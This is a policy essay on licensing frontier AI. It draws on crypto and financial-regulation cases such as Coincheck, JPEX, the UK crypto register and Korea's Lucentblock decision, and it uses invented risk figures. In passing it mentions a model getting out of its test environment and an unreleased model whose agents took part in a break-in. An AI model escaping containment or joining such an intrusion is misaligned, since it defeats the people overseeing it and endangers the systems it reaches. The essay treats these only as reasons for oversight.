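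The proposal needs no new law, but its weak point is the agencies that would receive the reports. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is not a financial regulator, so it would need access to a system built for other officials. Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely, and a report that explains how a model got out of its test environment could help someone make it happen again. The states would get earlier warning, but none would gain the power to stop a release, because their laws require reports and frameworks rather than permission.

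Laws in California, New York and Illinois also contain a form of recognition, since they let developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026)). The equivalence condition lets a state stop accepting a federal standard that becomes much weaker than its own, a safeguard that MiCA lacks in practice.

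### Who reviews models in Washington

The federal review of frontier models doesn't fully match any of the four forms. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release on a voluntary basis, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Another part of the Commerce Department runs export controls, and the White House task force collects incident reports.

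No public rule settles what happens if these agencies disagree. Because export controls rest on separate powers, another agency can block a developer's product even after the developer has satisfied the lead agency, which amounts to an unwritten veto. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), informal negotiations ended the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Several proposals would simplify this shared review. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The James Madison Institute favours a lighter arrangement, proposed by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which developers would share models that have materially new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. The government could then prepare its defences but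 could not block the release. The institute fears that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool of the next administration. Voluntary sharing avoids that danger, but it is useless against developers that decline to share, and those are the developers a licence is meant for.

### A self-regulator for AI

In July 2026 many of the people who would be regulated backed another idea, a self-regulatory organisation. This is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

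Thomas had proposed an AI version in April, and Google adopted the structure in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for an industry-funded standards body. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the US, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator under the SEC. Trump had not yet reviewed that plan, and it was unclear who would pay for the body or what tests it would run. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis' version (Claims Journal, republishing Bloomberg, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog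 to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

Thomas gives the most detailed design:

- **Membership.** Every developer of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must belong. Foreign developers must follow the rules but get no vote.
- **Board.** Independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. (FINRA has 12 public members and 10 from industry.) A new independent member needs a majority from each group.
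- **Rules.** The supervising agency must approve each rule. It can also demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the answer is inadequate.
- **Enforcement.** Staff examine developers throughout a model's life. Models for internal use must pass the tests too. A developer can appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.
- **Money.** A levy on companies that supply computing power pays for the body, so it does not depend on any one developer.

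This design is another form of joint review, in which the industry's examiners look first and an agency can overrule them. The SEC has the most experience with self-regulators, but it can't evaluate biological or cyber threats and lacks the security clearances. Thomas would rather build the supervisor from CAISI's testing staff inside the Commerce Department. He rejects committees of several agencies because they have proved cumbersome, citing the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American financial regulators. Industry funding is meant to attract experts, since good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress pays civil servants.

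The obvious danger is capture, in which the industry ends up controlling the body that is supposed to control it. Credit-rating agencies are the usual example. Bond issuers paid for the ratings on their own bonds, and those ratings misled investors before the 2008 crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that FINRA's public members can grow closer to the industry over time. The Council wants the people who define "safe" to receive no industry money, while companies pay for shared testing equipment.

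The supporters have three replies. An earlier Lawfare article, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, argues that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so a formal process with outsiders on the board would be an improvement. Thomas adds that rivals want each other examined, since each rule costs some firms more than others. Finally, the supervisor can act when the body does not.

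The argument about rivals is the least convincing for AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have fewer than ten. Those few would easily agree to oppose rules that cost all of them money, such as a longer wait before release. Thomas' supervisor could still impose such a rule, so the scheme depends on a competent agency that does more than read the self-regulator's report. Otherwise, the industry's examiners would in effect be the only reviewers.

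The Council on Foreign Relations raises two problems that did not arise with stockbrokers. The first is security, because the body's findings could be national security secrets and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies. The second is that foreign governments might refuse to accept the verdicts of a body funded by American companies. Legislation would have to settle the security problem before the body received its first model. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary version.

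### Japan's exchange association

Japan divides oversight of crypto exchanges between a state regulator, the Financial Services Agency (FSA), and an industry association. In January 2018 thieves took tokens worth more than $500 million from the exchange Coincheck. The licensed exchanges then formed the Japan Virtual and Crypto Assets Exchange Association, which the FSA recognised as a self-regulator that October. The association writes rules for its members, inspects them and screens new tokens before members offer them. Since 2020 the FSA has been able to refuse registration to a firm that neither belongs to the association nor has equivalent rules of its own, so membership is close to compulsory.

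The association wrote its first rules within months, much faster than Japan amended its law. But the rules were not always strict enough for the government. The association let customers bet up to four times their deposit, and the government cut the limit to two times in 2020. Here the arrangement worked roughly as its designers would hope, with the industry writing a rule quickly and the supervisor tightening it later.

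The main complaint then became that exchanges waited a long time for the association to screen new tokens, while foreign platforms could offer them at once. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that the FSA had reprimanded the association for delays, including delays to its anti-money-laundering rules, and for poor communication between its directors, staff and members. People familiar with the association told the newspaper that many of its staff were retirees from banks, brokerages and government departments who knew little about the technology.

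The association's record counts against the claim that an industry body will be faster and more expert than a government office. It was legally set up as an expert body, but its staff lacked its members' understanding of crypto. Slow approval of new tokens can be defended as partly the purpose of screening, since approving a worthless token quickly does not help customers. That defense does not cover the delay in its rules against money laundering, which the association had every reason to finish.

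Both faults have remedies. In 2022 the association introduced a "green list" of tokens that several members already handled, which other exchanges could then offer without screening them separately. Thomas' design would add deadlines set by the supervisor and salaries high enough to attract engineers. Secondments, which the earlier Lawfare article also proposes, would bring in current staff from the developers, though those staff would also bring their employers' interests.

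A green list would only partly work for AI. It works for tokens because one that has traded for months on several exchanges has a track record. A slightly altered version of an approved AI model also has a record, so a reviewer could pass it quickly. But the models that most need review are new ones with abilities nobody has seen before, and they would still have to wait in the queue.

### Private verifiers

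A self-regulator is one body to which every developer belongs. Private verification organisations would be competing firms that the state licenses to check developers for a fee. The FRONTIER Act would license such verifiers to judge the largest developers' precautions. A New York bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power developers use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

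Under this approach, the state has to examine only a few verifiers rather than every model, and competing firms may recruit experts faster than a ministry or a single association could. But if developers choose their verifier, the shopping that France complained of can happen inside one country. With the miss rates used earlier, a developer that quietly submitted a dangerous model to three verifiers and published only the best report would get a passing report 66% of the time. Even if developers don't do this, a verifier known for refusing models may lose its customers.

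The regulator could assign verifiers and pay them from a levy, so developers would not choose their own. It could also require developers to disclose every verifier they have approached and every report they have received. Hong Kong takes a middle course, in which crypto platforms propose assessors and the regulator vets them.

Verifiers also need access to the model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, outside evaluators now get access at the developer's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. A licence could require developers to give access, and evaluators would be freer to report unfavourable findings if developers could not shut them out afterwards.

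A harder obstacle is that there is no agreed way to measure what the verifiers would certify. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's plan for presenting a sequence of steps as a list of duties, without stating the prerequisites. Verification has the same problem, because it requires common tests and a pass mark. Until those exist, two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer would have a defensible reason to hire the more lenient one.

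## Firms already operating and firms out of reach

The agencies can examine only firms that apply, however well they divide the work. When a licence becomes compulsory, some firms already have thousands of customers, and others serve the same customers from abroad and do not intend to apply.

Transitional permission lets a firm that is already operating continue while the authority decides its application. Without it, existing firms would have to close at once, and their customers might have to sell in a hurry or struggle to get their money back. But it also gives firms an official status before anyone has checked them, and customers may assume that an applicant is nearly as safe as a licensee. Japan, Hong Kong and the UK all let existing crypto firms continue, on different terms.

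### Japan and the Coincheck theft

Japan began registering crypto exchanges in April 2017. Exchanges already in business had six months to apply and could keep trading until the state regulator, the FSA, reached a decision. The FSA (2018) explained in an interim report on its inspections, *仮想通貨交換業者等の検査・モニタリング 中間とりまとめ*, that stopping these firms during the review might have caused confusion and losses for their customers.

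Coincheck was one of Japan's largest exchanges when it applied in September 2017. According to Euromoney's *Japan’s FSA defends approach after Coincheck fraud*, its first attempt failed, apparently because of weaknesses in its systems, and the FSA asked for improvements but let it keep trading. DW described the application as still pending because of concerns about security gaps. In both accounts, officials doubted the exchange's security before the theft.

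On 26 January 2018, thieves used a stolen key to take 523 million NEM tokens from about 260,000 Coincheck customers. The company had kept the tokens in a "hot wallet", meaning storage connected to the internet. It promised to refund all the customers.

The FSA then inspected all 16 exchanges that were trading under transitional permission. It found that eight or more had too few computer staff for their volume of business and no plan for a cyberattack. It found worse faults at fewer firms, including one that had temporarily used customers' money for other purposes and another where staff had pushed up a token's price by repeatedly matching high buy orders. An internal auditor had reported no problems in areas the auditor had never examined.

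By August the FSA had refused one of the 16 firms, and 12 had moved to withdraw, though one of those turned out not to be running an exchange. The FSA was still considering the other three, including Coincheck, which a larger financial group had bought. It registered Coincheck the following January.

Registered exchanges had problems too. By September 2018, Japan's FSA had ordered ten transitional firms and seven registered ones to suspend or improve their business, according to its *仮想通貨交換業者に対するこれまでの対応等* (2018). Rapid growth seems to have been the main cause. Total assets at the 17 exchanges that supplied figures rose from 106 billion to 693 billion yen in a year. Across all 32 firms, each employee looked after an average of 3.3 billion yen of customers' assets, and three quarters of the firms had fewer than 20 staff. The FSA's examinations of registered firms soon went out of date, and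 the transitional firms grew just as quickly without having passed one.

FSA officials told Euromoney that transitional firms had to follow the same rules as registered ones. That was true, but nobody had yet established whether the transitional firms were following them. A banker in Tokyo said investors reasoned that "if the FSA is regulating them, they must be OK". The officials replied that the state was regulating exchanges, not endorsing crypto.

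Japan changed its law again in 2019. Existing firms that needed the new registration had six months to apply and had to stop after 18 months if they still did not have it, according to IFLR's *Japan*.

### Hong Kong's applicants and JPEX

Hong Kong let existing platforms operate without a licence for a year from 1 June 2023. After that, only licensees and "deemed-to-be-licensed" applicants could continue, and the markets regulator, the SFC, could deny deemed status to a platform with no reasonable prospect of meeting the rules. Some firms tried to exploit this. SFC's *Warning* (2023) reported that unlicensed platforms were setting up new companies in anticipation of the arrangement, some with products the new rules did not allow.

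The terms were stricter than Japan's. In May 2024 the SFC told the remaining applicants that it did not expect them to market their services actively or take on new retail clients until they had proved that their controls worked. It promised to quickly refuse any applicant that broke a key investor-protection rule, and to ask refused platforms for a plan to close in an orderly way.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) inspected all 11 applicants and found outdated encryption, weak controls on who could access their systems and poor separation of clients' money from the platforms' own, according to Charltons' *Hong Kong January 2025 VATP SFC compliance requirements* (2025). Some platforms had broken the rule that 98% of clients' tokens must stay in "cold wallets", which have no internet connection. Several accepted users from places where they were not supposed to do business.

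By 28 August 2025, almost fifteen months after the deadline, the SFC had licensed seven of the 11 platforms, and the other four could still operate while they waited. Japan's inspections removed most of the transitional firms, whereas Hong Kong's mostly led platforms to fix their controls. The freeze on new retail clients may have helped by keeping platforms from outgrowing their controls in the meantime.

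Hong Kong's largest loss came from JPEX, a platform that had never applied for a licence. It advertised widely and offered around 20% annual interest on crypto deposits. The SFC began enquiries in March 2022 and put JPEX on its public Alert List that July. Over the next fourteen months, the SFC and a sister body issued at least nine general warnings about unlicensed platforms, according to the SFC's *Statement on JPEX* (2023). The SFC named JPEX again on 13 September 2023, when customers were already complaining that they could not withdraw their tokens.

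JPEX collapsed that month. Telecom companies blocked its website, reportedly at the request of the police, only after the arrests had begun (HKFP 2023). By November 2025 the police had charged 16 people and put the losses at 1.6 billion Hong Kong dollars (about $205 million) from more than 2,500 victims, according to RTHK's *16 charged over JPEX crypto trading platform scam* (2025). They had frozen assets worth about 14% of the losses. Two suspected masterminds were still on the run.

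The transition year probably made the JPEX fraud easier. An established platform could lawfully operate without a licence that year, so customers could not treat a missing licence as a warning. According to the SFC's *Warning statement on unregulated virtual asset trading platform*, influencers and currency shops falsely suggested that JPEX had applied for a licence. Prosecutors accuse one defendant of saying JPEX was on track to get one (TVB's *JPEX fraud case*).

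The SFC had not published the names of applicants, but it began doing so within two weeks of the JPEX collapse (Liu, 2023, *SFC to list suspicious platforms in wake of JPEX scandal*). A list of applicants lets customers catch firms that falsely claim to have applied, though it also gives publicity to unapproved firms.

### The UK's temporary register

From January 2020, British crypto firms had to follow the money-laundering rules and register with the FCA, which could not process the applications in time. By March 2021 it had received 209 applications and registered four firms, while 39 had withdrawn and 166 were still waiting, according to figures the FCA released under the freedom of information law.

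It therefore opened a temporary register for existing firms that had applied by mid-December 2020, and moved the deadline twice:

- The register was first due to close on 9 July 2021.
- The FCA extended it to 31 March 2022. It said that many firms were not meeting the standards and that an unprecedented number had withdrawn (FCA's *Temporary Registration Regime extended for cryptoasset businesses*).
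- On 30 March 2022 it kept the register open for a few firms that were, for example, appealing or closing down (Regulation Tomorrow (2022)). Vixio's *FCA Extends Temporary Regime For Crypto Registration* (2022) counted twelve.

In all, 106 firms had temporary registration (FCA's *Information on registration applications under 5MLD for the use of cryptoassets* (2022)). By October 2023 the FCA had processed 310 applications of every kind. It had registered 43 firms, or 14%, and 225 had withdrawn (FIN.'s *FCA updates crypto application stats* (2023)), which leaves 42 that it rejected or refused. The success rate was still 14% after 336 applications, according to City AM's *FCA goes six months without registering a single crypto firm*.

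The firms on the temporary register may have done better or worse than other applicants. But if their success rate was near 14%, most of the 106 firms trading with the FCA's permission could not meet its standards. Those standards covered only money laundering, so even the firms that passed had not shown that customers' money was safe with them.

The three countries' terms differed in ways that matter for any later scheme:

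| | Japan, 2017–18 | Hong Kong, from June 2024 | UK, 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms carrying on | 16 when Coincheck lost its tokens | 11 | 106 |
| Growth while waiting | No special limit | No active marketing or new retail clients expected | No special limit |
| End date | The FSA's decision | The SFC's decision | Fixed, then extended twice |
| Inspection on site | All, after the theft | All, from the start | Not a general condition |
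| Outcome | 1 refused, 12 withdrawing, 3 under review by August 2018 | 7 licensed, 4 waiting by August 2025 | About 14% of all decided applications succeeded |

### How far bans and fines work

The JPEX case shows the weakness of warnings. A regulator can easily issue one, but people have to notice it, believe it and turn down a promised 20% return. Later enforcement caught promoters and currency dealers in Hong Kong more easily than the people suspected of running the scheme.

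Investigations of unlicensed firms are slow, and many end without enforcement. South Africa's financial regulator had opened 81 investigations into possible unlicensed crypto businesses and closed 30 of them without enforcement, mainly because the firms had stopped trading or were dormant (FAnews). The other 51 were still open. In Japan, the FSA had publicly named only two overseas firms for operating without registration by August 2018. It noted that hardly any foreign authority licensed exchanges at the time, so it had few counterparts to ask for help. Regulators have more counterparts now, but the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering, was still listing gaps in countries' crypto rules in July 2026 (FATF's *Virtual Assets* (2026)).

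A complete ban does not remove the demand either. China outlawed crypto trading in September 2021, and Chainalysis still ranked it tenth in the world for adoption the next year. Vietnam will face the same difficulty with its planned fines for trading elsewhere, because Vietnamese customers already have accounts on foreign platforms.

Pressure on the companies that connect exchanges to their customers has worked better. At the end of 2023 India's financial intelligence unit sent notices to nine foreign exchanges that had not registered, and asked for their websites to be blocked. Apple and Google then removed the exchanges' apps from their Indian stores. Binance and KuCoin both paid penalties and registered during 2024. The United States had even more leverage over Binance, because it needed American customers, dollars and banks. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to breaking American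 money-laundering and sanctions law and agreed to pay more than $4 billion.

Those two companies wanted to run lawful businesses on a large scale, which they could not do without app stores or banks. A small exchange that depends on customers who are avoiding the rules has much less to lose.

### Models already on the market

AI licensing would face the same dilemma from the start, because people and businesses already depend on the leading models. In June 2026, export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline. A licensing law that switched off every unlicensed model on its first day would cause the same kind of disruption on a much larger scale.

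The law could exempt every model released before that day, but developers would hurry to release models before it, much as Hong Kong's platforms set up new companies. Requiring a licence for every old model would waste the examiners' time on versions that hardly anyone uses. It would be better to require a licence for any model still on offer that the authority would select for review if it were new. Developers would either apply or retire the model, and many would probably retire it because models have short commercial lives.

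The financial cases suggest some terms for the period while a developer's application is pending. The regulator should examine security first, since Coincheck's permission to operate proved so costly because of a known security weakness. The developer should file a plan in advance for moving customers to another model, and if its application is refused, it should normally have time to carry out that plan. It should not advertise its pending status as approval.

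Hong Kong's freeze on new clients would need some adapting for AI models, where a freeze on new abilities would matter more. New tools, further training or more freedom to act without supervision can raise the danger to everyone at once, so the permission would cover the model as it stood on the starting day, plus repairs to its safeguards.

The end date is easier to set for AI than it was for British crypto firms. The FCA had hundreds of small applicants that it had never dealt with, whereas an AI authority would have perhaps ten large ones. The authority could still miss its deadline if it had too few evaluators or no agreed tests. The law should specify what happens in that case. The UK's repeated extensions are a reason to make the authority publish its grounds for any extension.

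Transitional permission should not cover publishing a model's weights, because nobody can undo publication if the application fails. A legislature worried that firms will rush to publish before the law takes effect could apply the law to any release after the day the bill was introduced, as governments sometimes do with tax changes.

### Downloadable, foreign and internal models

A licence can stop a developer within the country from publishing a new model's weights. For weights already public, the authority has to regulate the companies that offer the model as a service. It could require a licence from a cloud provider that sells access to a downloadable model. The provider knows little about how the developer trained the model, but it has the weights, so the provider and the authority can run every test without the developer's consent.

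This would leave out people who run the model on their own machines. A model with a trillion parameters, each taking up half a byte, needs 500 gigabytes of memory, or at least five data-centre chips with 100 gigabytes each. That is too much for an ordinary home computer, but a small company or a criminal group could easily afford the chips. Smaller models trained on a large model's answers need far less memory, though they are usually less capable.

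Foreign developers that keep their weights private are easier to deal with, because their customers must connect to their servers. The authority can cut them off from business customers, app stores and local payment, as India did with the exchanges. Individuals could still get through with software that hides their location, much as users from restricted places got into Hong Kong's platforms. Developers also know that a government whose own companies are far behind the frontier would lose a lot by shutting foreign ones out.

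Models that a company uses only internally create a different gap. The developer is nearby and well known, but internal use falls outside the licence because the law applies only to "deployment", meaning release to customers. Such a law would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

The law could count internal use as deployment once the model can reach the internet or staff use it for real work on the company's own systems. The authority needs test results to decide, but testing a dangerous model is itself risky, so it would first have to permit tests under set conditions, such as an isolated network and a limit on the number of copies. It would also have to find out that the model existed. Records from data centres would show a large training run but little about what the finished model was doing, so the authority would need inspectors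 inside the company and protection for staff who report breaches.

### Whether the gaps defeat a licence

Opponents can argue that these gaps are worse for AI than for finance. An unlicensed exchange used by 1% of investors exposes roughly that 1%, but if 1% of AI users move to an unlicensed model, they may include the people who want to build a weapon. The licence would then delay honest users and add to their expenses while hardly affecting the dangerous ones, and foreign developers who ignored it would gain customers.

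Some invented figures show how much depends on who moves. Take the earlier example of a million users who each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Suppose that licensed safeguards cut each user's risk to a tenth, and that 1% of users move to an equally capable model without safeguards:

| Who moves to the unlicensed model | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no licence | 63% |
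| 1% of users, no more dangerous than the rest | 10% |
| 1% of users, who carry half of all the risk | 42% |

In the last case the licence cuts the expected number of disasters by nearly half, which is far less than its designers hoped for. It would do more if the unlicensed model were less capable, as it would be if downloadable models trailed the best private ones. The licence would then delay the spread of a dangerous ability by the length of that lag, which would help if defenders used the time to repair software or prepare treatments. The licence would be much less useful if the leading model came from a developer beyond the regulator's reach.

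The usual reply is that financial licences work even though some firms evade them. They work when regulators can reach large customers and payment channels, because a firm needs both to grow. AI has something similar. Banks, hospitals and public bodies have lawyers and insurers, and few would build a service on a model that their own government had refused to license. Cloud providers resemble payment channels because they know who pays for computing power, and anyone without their own data centre will usually need them to train a large model or run thousands of copies.

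The resemblance does not hold for small users. A crypto customer normally has to move money through a bank to get in and out, even for a small trade, but a group that owns a few chips can run a downloaded model without going through anyone. A bank also sees each transfer, while a cloud provider that respects its customers' privacy sees mainly how much computing power they use and may not know which model they are running.

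A licence enforced through these companies should therefore work best against careless commercial use and dangers that grow with scale, such as large numbers of autonomous agents. It would do little to stop a small group from misusing a downloaded model, because the only effective time to prevent that is before someone publishes the weights.

Cloud providers also have a stake in the outcome. Google sells cloud computing and owns one of the three leading developers, while Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in the other two. They have good reason to cut off an unlicensed rival but much less reason to report their own partner, so an authority that relied on them would have to audit their records itself.

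## Capital requirements and caps on the number of licences

Some firms stay outside a licensing scheme by choice, but three kinds of rule can keep out firms that want to join. A capital requirement sets how much of the owners' money a firm must have, qualification rules set standards for owners, managers and staff, and a numerical cap limits how many licences the state will issue. People often confuse the three because each reduces the number of firms in the market, and Vietnam's pilot uses all of them.

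| Barrier | Reason offered | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | The firm can absorb losses and repay customers, and its owners have something to lose | Firms that failed repaid their customers from their own money |
| Qualifications | Dishonest or incompetent people do not get control of customers' assets | Firms that met the standard had fewer thefts and failures than similar firms that did not |
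| Cap on numbers | Trading stays concentrated, and the authority can watch each firm closely | Customers could buy and sell more easily, or supervisors found faults sooner, than with more firms |

A firm can raise money and hire people to meet the requirements for a licence, but if the number of licences is capped, nothing the firm does will get it one once the state has issued them all.

Vietnam's minimum capital requirement of about $380 million is less than the value of the tokens stolen from Coincheck in a single theft. Unless the rules also require a firm to keep a minimum amount in reserve, it can spend its owners' initial capital on salaries, and that money then no longer protects anyone.

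When a cap makes licences scarce, the authority has to rank the applicants. A firm then needs more capital and better-qualified owners than its rivals, not just the minimum required. This happened in South Korea.

### Lucentblock and Korea's two licences

Lucentblock, which Huh Se-young founded in 2018, let people buy and sell small stakes in properties worth tens of billions of won. Trust companies held the buildings and issued certificates to investors, while the start-up found the investors and ran the trading. South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), admitted it to the state's regulatory sandbox in 2021. *Pioneer to outsider* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lucentblock attracted 500,000 customers and raised about 30 billion won ($22.65 million), which works out to about $45 per customer.

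In September 2025 the FSC announced a permanent licence for platforms that trade such stakes, and said it would grant at most two. FSC (2025) explained that the market was young and that concentrating trade on a few platforms would help prices form and let investors compare products. Outside experts would score all applicants together, giving extra credit to consortia, securities firms that specialise in small companies, and applicants able to open quickly.

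Bloomingbit's *STO full-scale start?* reported that three groups had applied by the end of October. Lucentblock's rivals were KDX, which includes the Korea Exchange and more than 20 securities firms, and NXT, led by the trading platform Nextrade. Critics complained that neither rival had a record in the business, though one of NXT's members, Musicow, already ran a platform for trading shares in music royalties.

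On 7 January 2026 a commission under the FSC chose KDX and NXT. Lucentblock protested publicly, and a week later the FSC left the matter off its agenda (Asia Business Daily's *Approval for Fractional Investment OTC Marketplace Halted Amid Controversy*). President Lee Jae-myung then raised the fairness of licensing at a cabinet meeting. On 13 February the FSC confirmed the choice and published an unusually long, 19-page explanation. NXT had scored 750 points, KDX 725 and Lucentblock 653.

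The FSC gave three main reasons, which Park, in *Fractional investment license mentioned by President Lee*, sets out:

- Lucentblock had much less capital than its rivals, and its plans for raising more depended on circumstances.
- It had experience of running a platform but no long-term strategy for running an exchange, and its internal rules and grasp of the law were weak.
- Its largest shareholder and related parties held 51%, so it looked like one person's company and not a real consortium. Lucentblock says the 51% figure is wrong (Bloomingbit's *Lucentblock rebuts FSC assessment criteria*).

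The FSC added that time in the sandbox neither guaranteed a firm a licence nor gave it exclusive rights. In Asia Business Daily's *Despite the controversy, FSC sticks to its 'fractional exchange' decision*, a securities industry official defended the result, saying that the state was choosing an organisation to entrust with a market, not the most innovative company.

These reasons concern capital and qualifications, and they are reasonable for a firm that a market will depend on. But the score of 653 points shows only that Lucentblock came third. If there had been only a minimum standard, the FSC would have had to say whether the firm was fit to operate and, if not, what it needed to fix.

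### Lucentblock's complaints and the outcome so far

One of Lucentblock's three complaints was that Nextrade had misused material shared under a non-disclosure agreement (The Korea Times' *Nextrade, Korea Exchange consortia win nod for STO platforms* (2026)). The FSC responded by attaching a condition to NXT's preliminary licence, under which it would suspend the final review if the competition authority opened a formal investigation. According to Nextrade's account, reported in Herald Business' *Fair Trade Commission*, the authority found no evidence in June that Nextrade had used Lucentblock's technology, and considered the material hard to classify as technology.

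Huh also says the FSC ignored a special act meant to give sandbox firms a period of exclusive operation once they had proved a new service, but the FSC interprets the law differently.

The third complaint has been the most persistent. According to Huh, the FSC's nine members never voted on the cap of two, which appeared only in a briefing. The FSC had told parliament that the cap was a formal resolution, then corrected this to a report; lawmakers pressed it about this on 22 October (한 (2026), in *조각투자 개장 앞두고 인가 논란 재점화*, on the news site Newsway). About 50 lawyers have since backed a campaign to obtain the documents and to give rejected firms a way to correct their faults and reapply (문 (2026), in *루센트블록 탈락 부른 '2곳 제한'*).

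Lucentblock has stopped new trading and now only manages the properties and pays out their income. It has applied for a licence to issue certificates, and it has offered to change its ownership if it can compete again for a trading licence. Seven lawmakers from both sides have raised concerns about the case, as has Park Yong-jin, vice chairman of the president's regulatory reform committee, who argued that the state should not let companies "run in the sandbox but then bench them" (Money Today's *Give Lucent Block a Chance to Try Again* (2026)). The FSC's chairman has left open issuing further licences if market conditions warrant them.

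The winners are not trading under the new licence either. Both applied for full licences on 10 August, and the industry expected a decision in September (Kim 2026, *Will the OTC Exchange for Fractional Investment Launch This Year?*). On 8 December they were still waiting for one and looked likely to miss the target date. A bill to make the certificates easier to issue was also at risk of being delayed until 2027 (송 2026, *조각투자 발행법 또 밀리나*).

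Nobody can yet tell whether the cap made trading easier, but it has already clearly hurt Lucentblock's customers. The FSC's reason for the cap is sound in principle, because buyers are less likely to find a seller when sellers are split among more platforms. Suppose that an average of six people a day want to sell a particular certificate, and that they act independently and are spread evenly over *n* platforms. The chance that a buyer on one platform finds no seller that day is then e^(−6/*n*), which is 0.25% with one platform, 5% with two and 14% with three.

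But a certificate's sellers split up across platforms only if more than one platform lists it. If each certificate traded on a single platform, a third licensee would take no sellers away from the other two. The FSC could have required this and licensed every firm that met the standard, without losing the benefit it wanted.

### Hong Kong's first stablecoin licences

Hong Kong has required issuers of stablecoins to hold a licence since 1 August 2025. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which acts as the city's central bank, had received 36 formal applications by the end of September. It granted the first two licences on 10 April 2026, according to its *Granting of stablecoin issuer licences* (2026). The Paypers' *Hong Kong issues stablecoin licences to HSBC and Anchorpoint Financial* (2026) reports that the HKMA missed its March target for the first licences.

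One licence went to HSBC and the other to Anchorpoint, a joint venture of Standard Chartered's Hong Kong bank, the telecom company HKT and the blockchain company Animoca Brands (Standard Chartered (2026)). HSBC and Standard Chartered are two of the three banks that issue the city's banknotes.

Hong Kong's capital requirement does not explain why it has licensed only two stablecoin issuers. The minimum for an issuer that is not a bank is 25 million Hong Kong dollars, about $3.2 million, which is less than a hundredth of what Vietnam requires of an exchange. The law does not limit the number of licences either. But in August the HKMA said it had not decided whether or when to grant more. It would first watch how the two licensees' coins worked in practice, then weigh the quality of the applications alongside market demand and international developments (TMTPost's *第二批稳定币牌照国庆前后发放？* (2026)).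 Applicants can do little about demand, however good their applications are, so this policy works as a cap with no fixed number.

Letting two firms go first is better justified in Hong Kong than in Korea, because the HKMA learns something from them before it admits the rest. It has learned slowly. HSBC's coin launched on 23 October and by early November had 50,000 users on a payment app with more than 3.3 million, while there were still two licensed issuers (China Money Network's *Hong Kong Expands Tokenized Debt Trials with Regulated Stablecoins* (2026)). Even if two large banking groups had perfect records, the HKMA would learn little about how a start-up would perform, and start-ups are the applicants it knows least about.

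### The three barriers applied to AI

There are so few frontier AI developers today that a cap on licences would do little except protect the firms that hold them. Korea's reason for a cap does not apply to frontier AI, because a person can use a model without having to find another person on the same platform.

A more serious argument for a cap is that each additional developer gives thieves another place from which to steal dangerous weights. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of a theft each year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 14% with three developers and 40% with ten. If the authority made each developer cut its risk to 1.5%, the chance with ten would also be 14%. A security standard can therefore reduce the risk as much as a cap would, while leaving room for newcomers that meet it.

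Fewer rivals might also mean less pressure to rush, though the three leaders' record on their own safety commitments is discouraging.

Qualification rules should transfer fairly well to frontier AI. An authority can ask small and large developers alike to employ competent security staff and name a manager with the power to stop a release.

A flat minimum capital requirement would serve little purpose. Vietnam's $380 million minimum is under 4% of the $10 billion in AI spending that would put a developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. A capital requirement could matter if developers also had a duty to pay for harm, because a firm that could never pay what it might owe, which economists call "judgment-proof", has too little reason to be careful.

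Take an invented developer worth $1 billion, whose model has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $50 million would halve that chance:

- The safeguard reduces the expected damage by 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, so it is worth buying.
- The developer can lose only what it has. The safeguard saves it 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million, so it does not buy it.
- If the developer had to have *K* dollars available to pay claims, the safeguard would pay for itself once 0.5% of *K* reached $50 million, which happens at $10 billion.

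A capital requirement would serve mainly to influence a developer's decisions before any harm occurs, since no payment makes up for mass deaths. It works only if the law makes the developer liable and a court can establish that the model caused the harm. The amount should also depend on what the model can do and not on the company's size, though this is hard on a start-up with a dangerous model. Insurance would help if insurers could price a risk with almost no history. Each American nuclear operator carries private insurance, and all of them must contribute if one has an accident that costs more than its policy covers. A similar pool could let a small AI developer get a licence without holding $10 billion of its own.

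### What smaller developers complained of in August 2026

On 4 August the White House presented its review framework for frontier models to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. Only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework's contents, according to a source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The terms are secret, so smaller developers don't know which models it covers or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.

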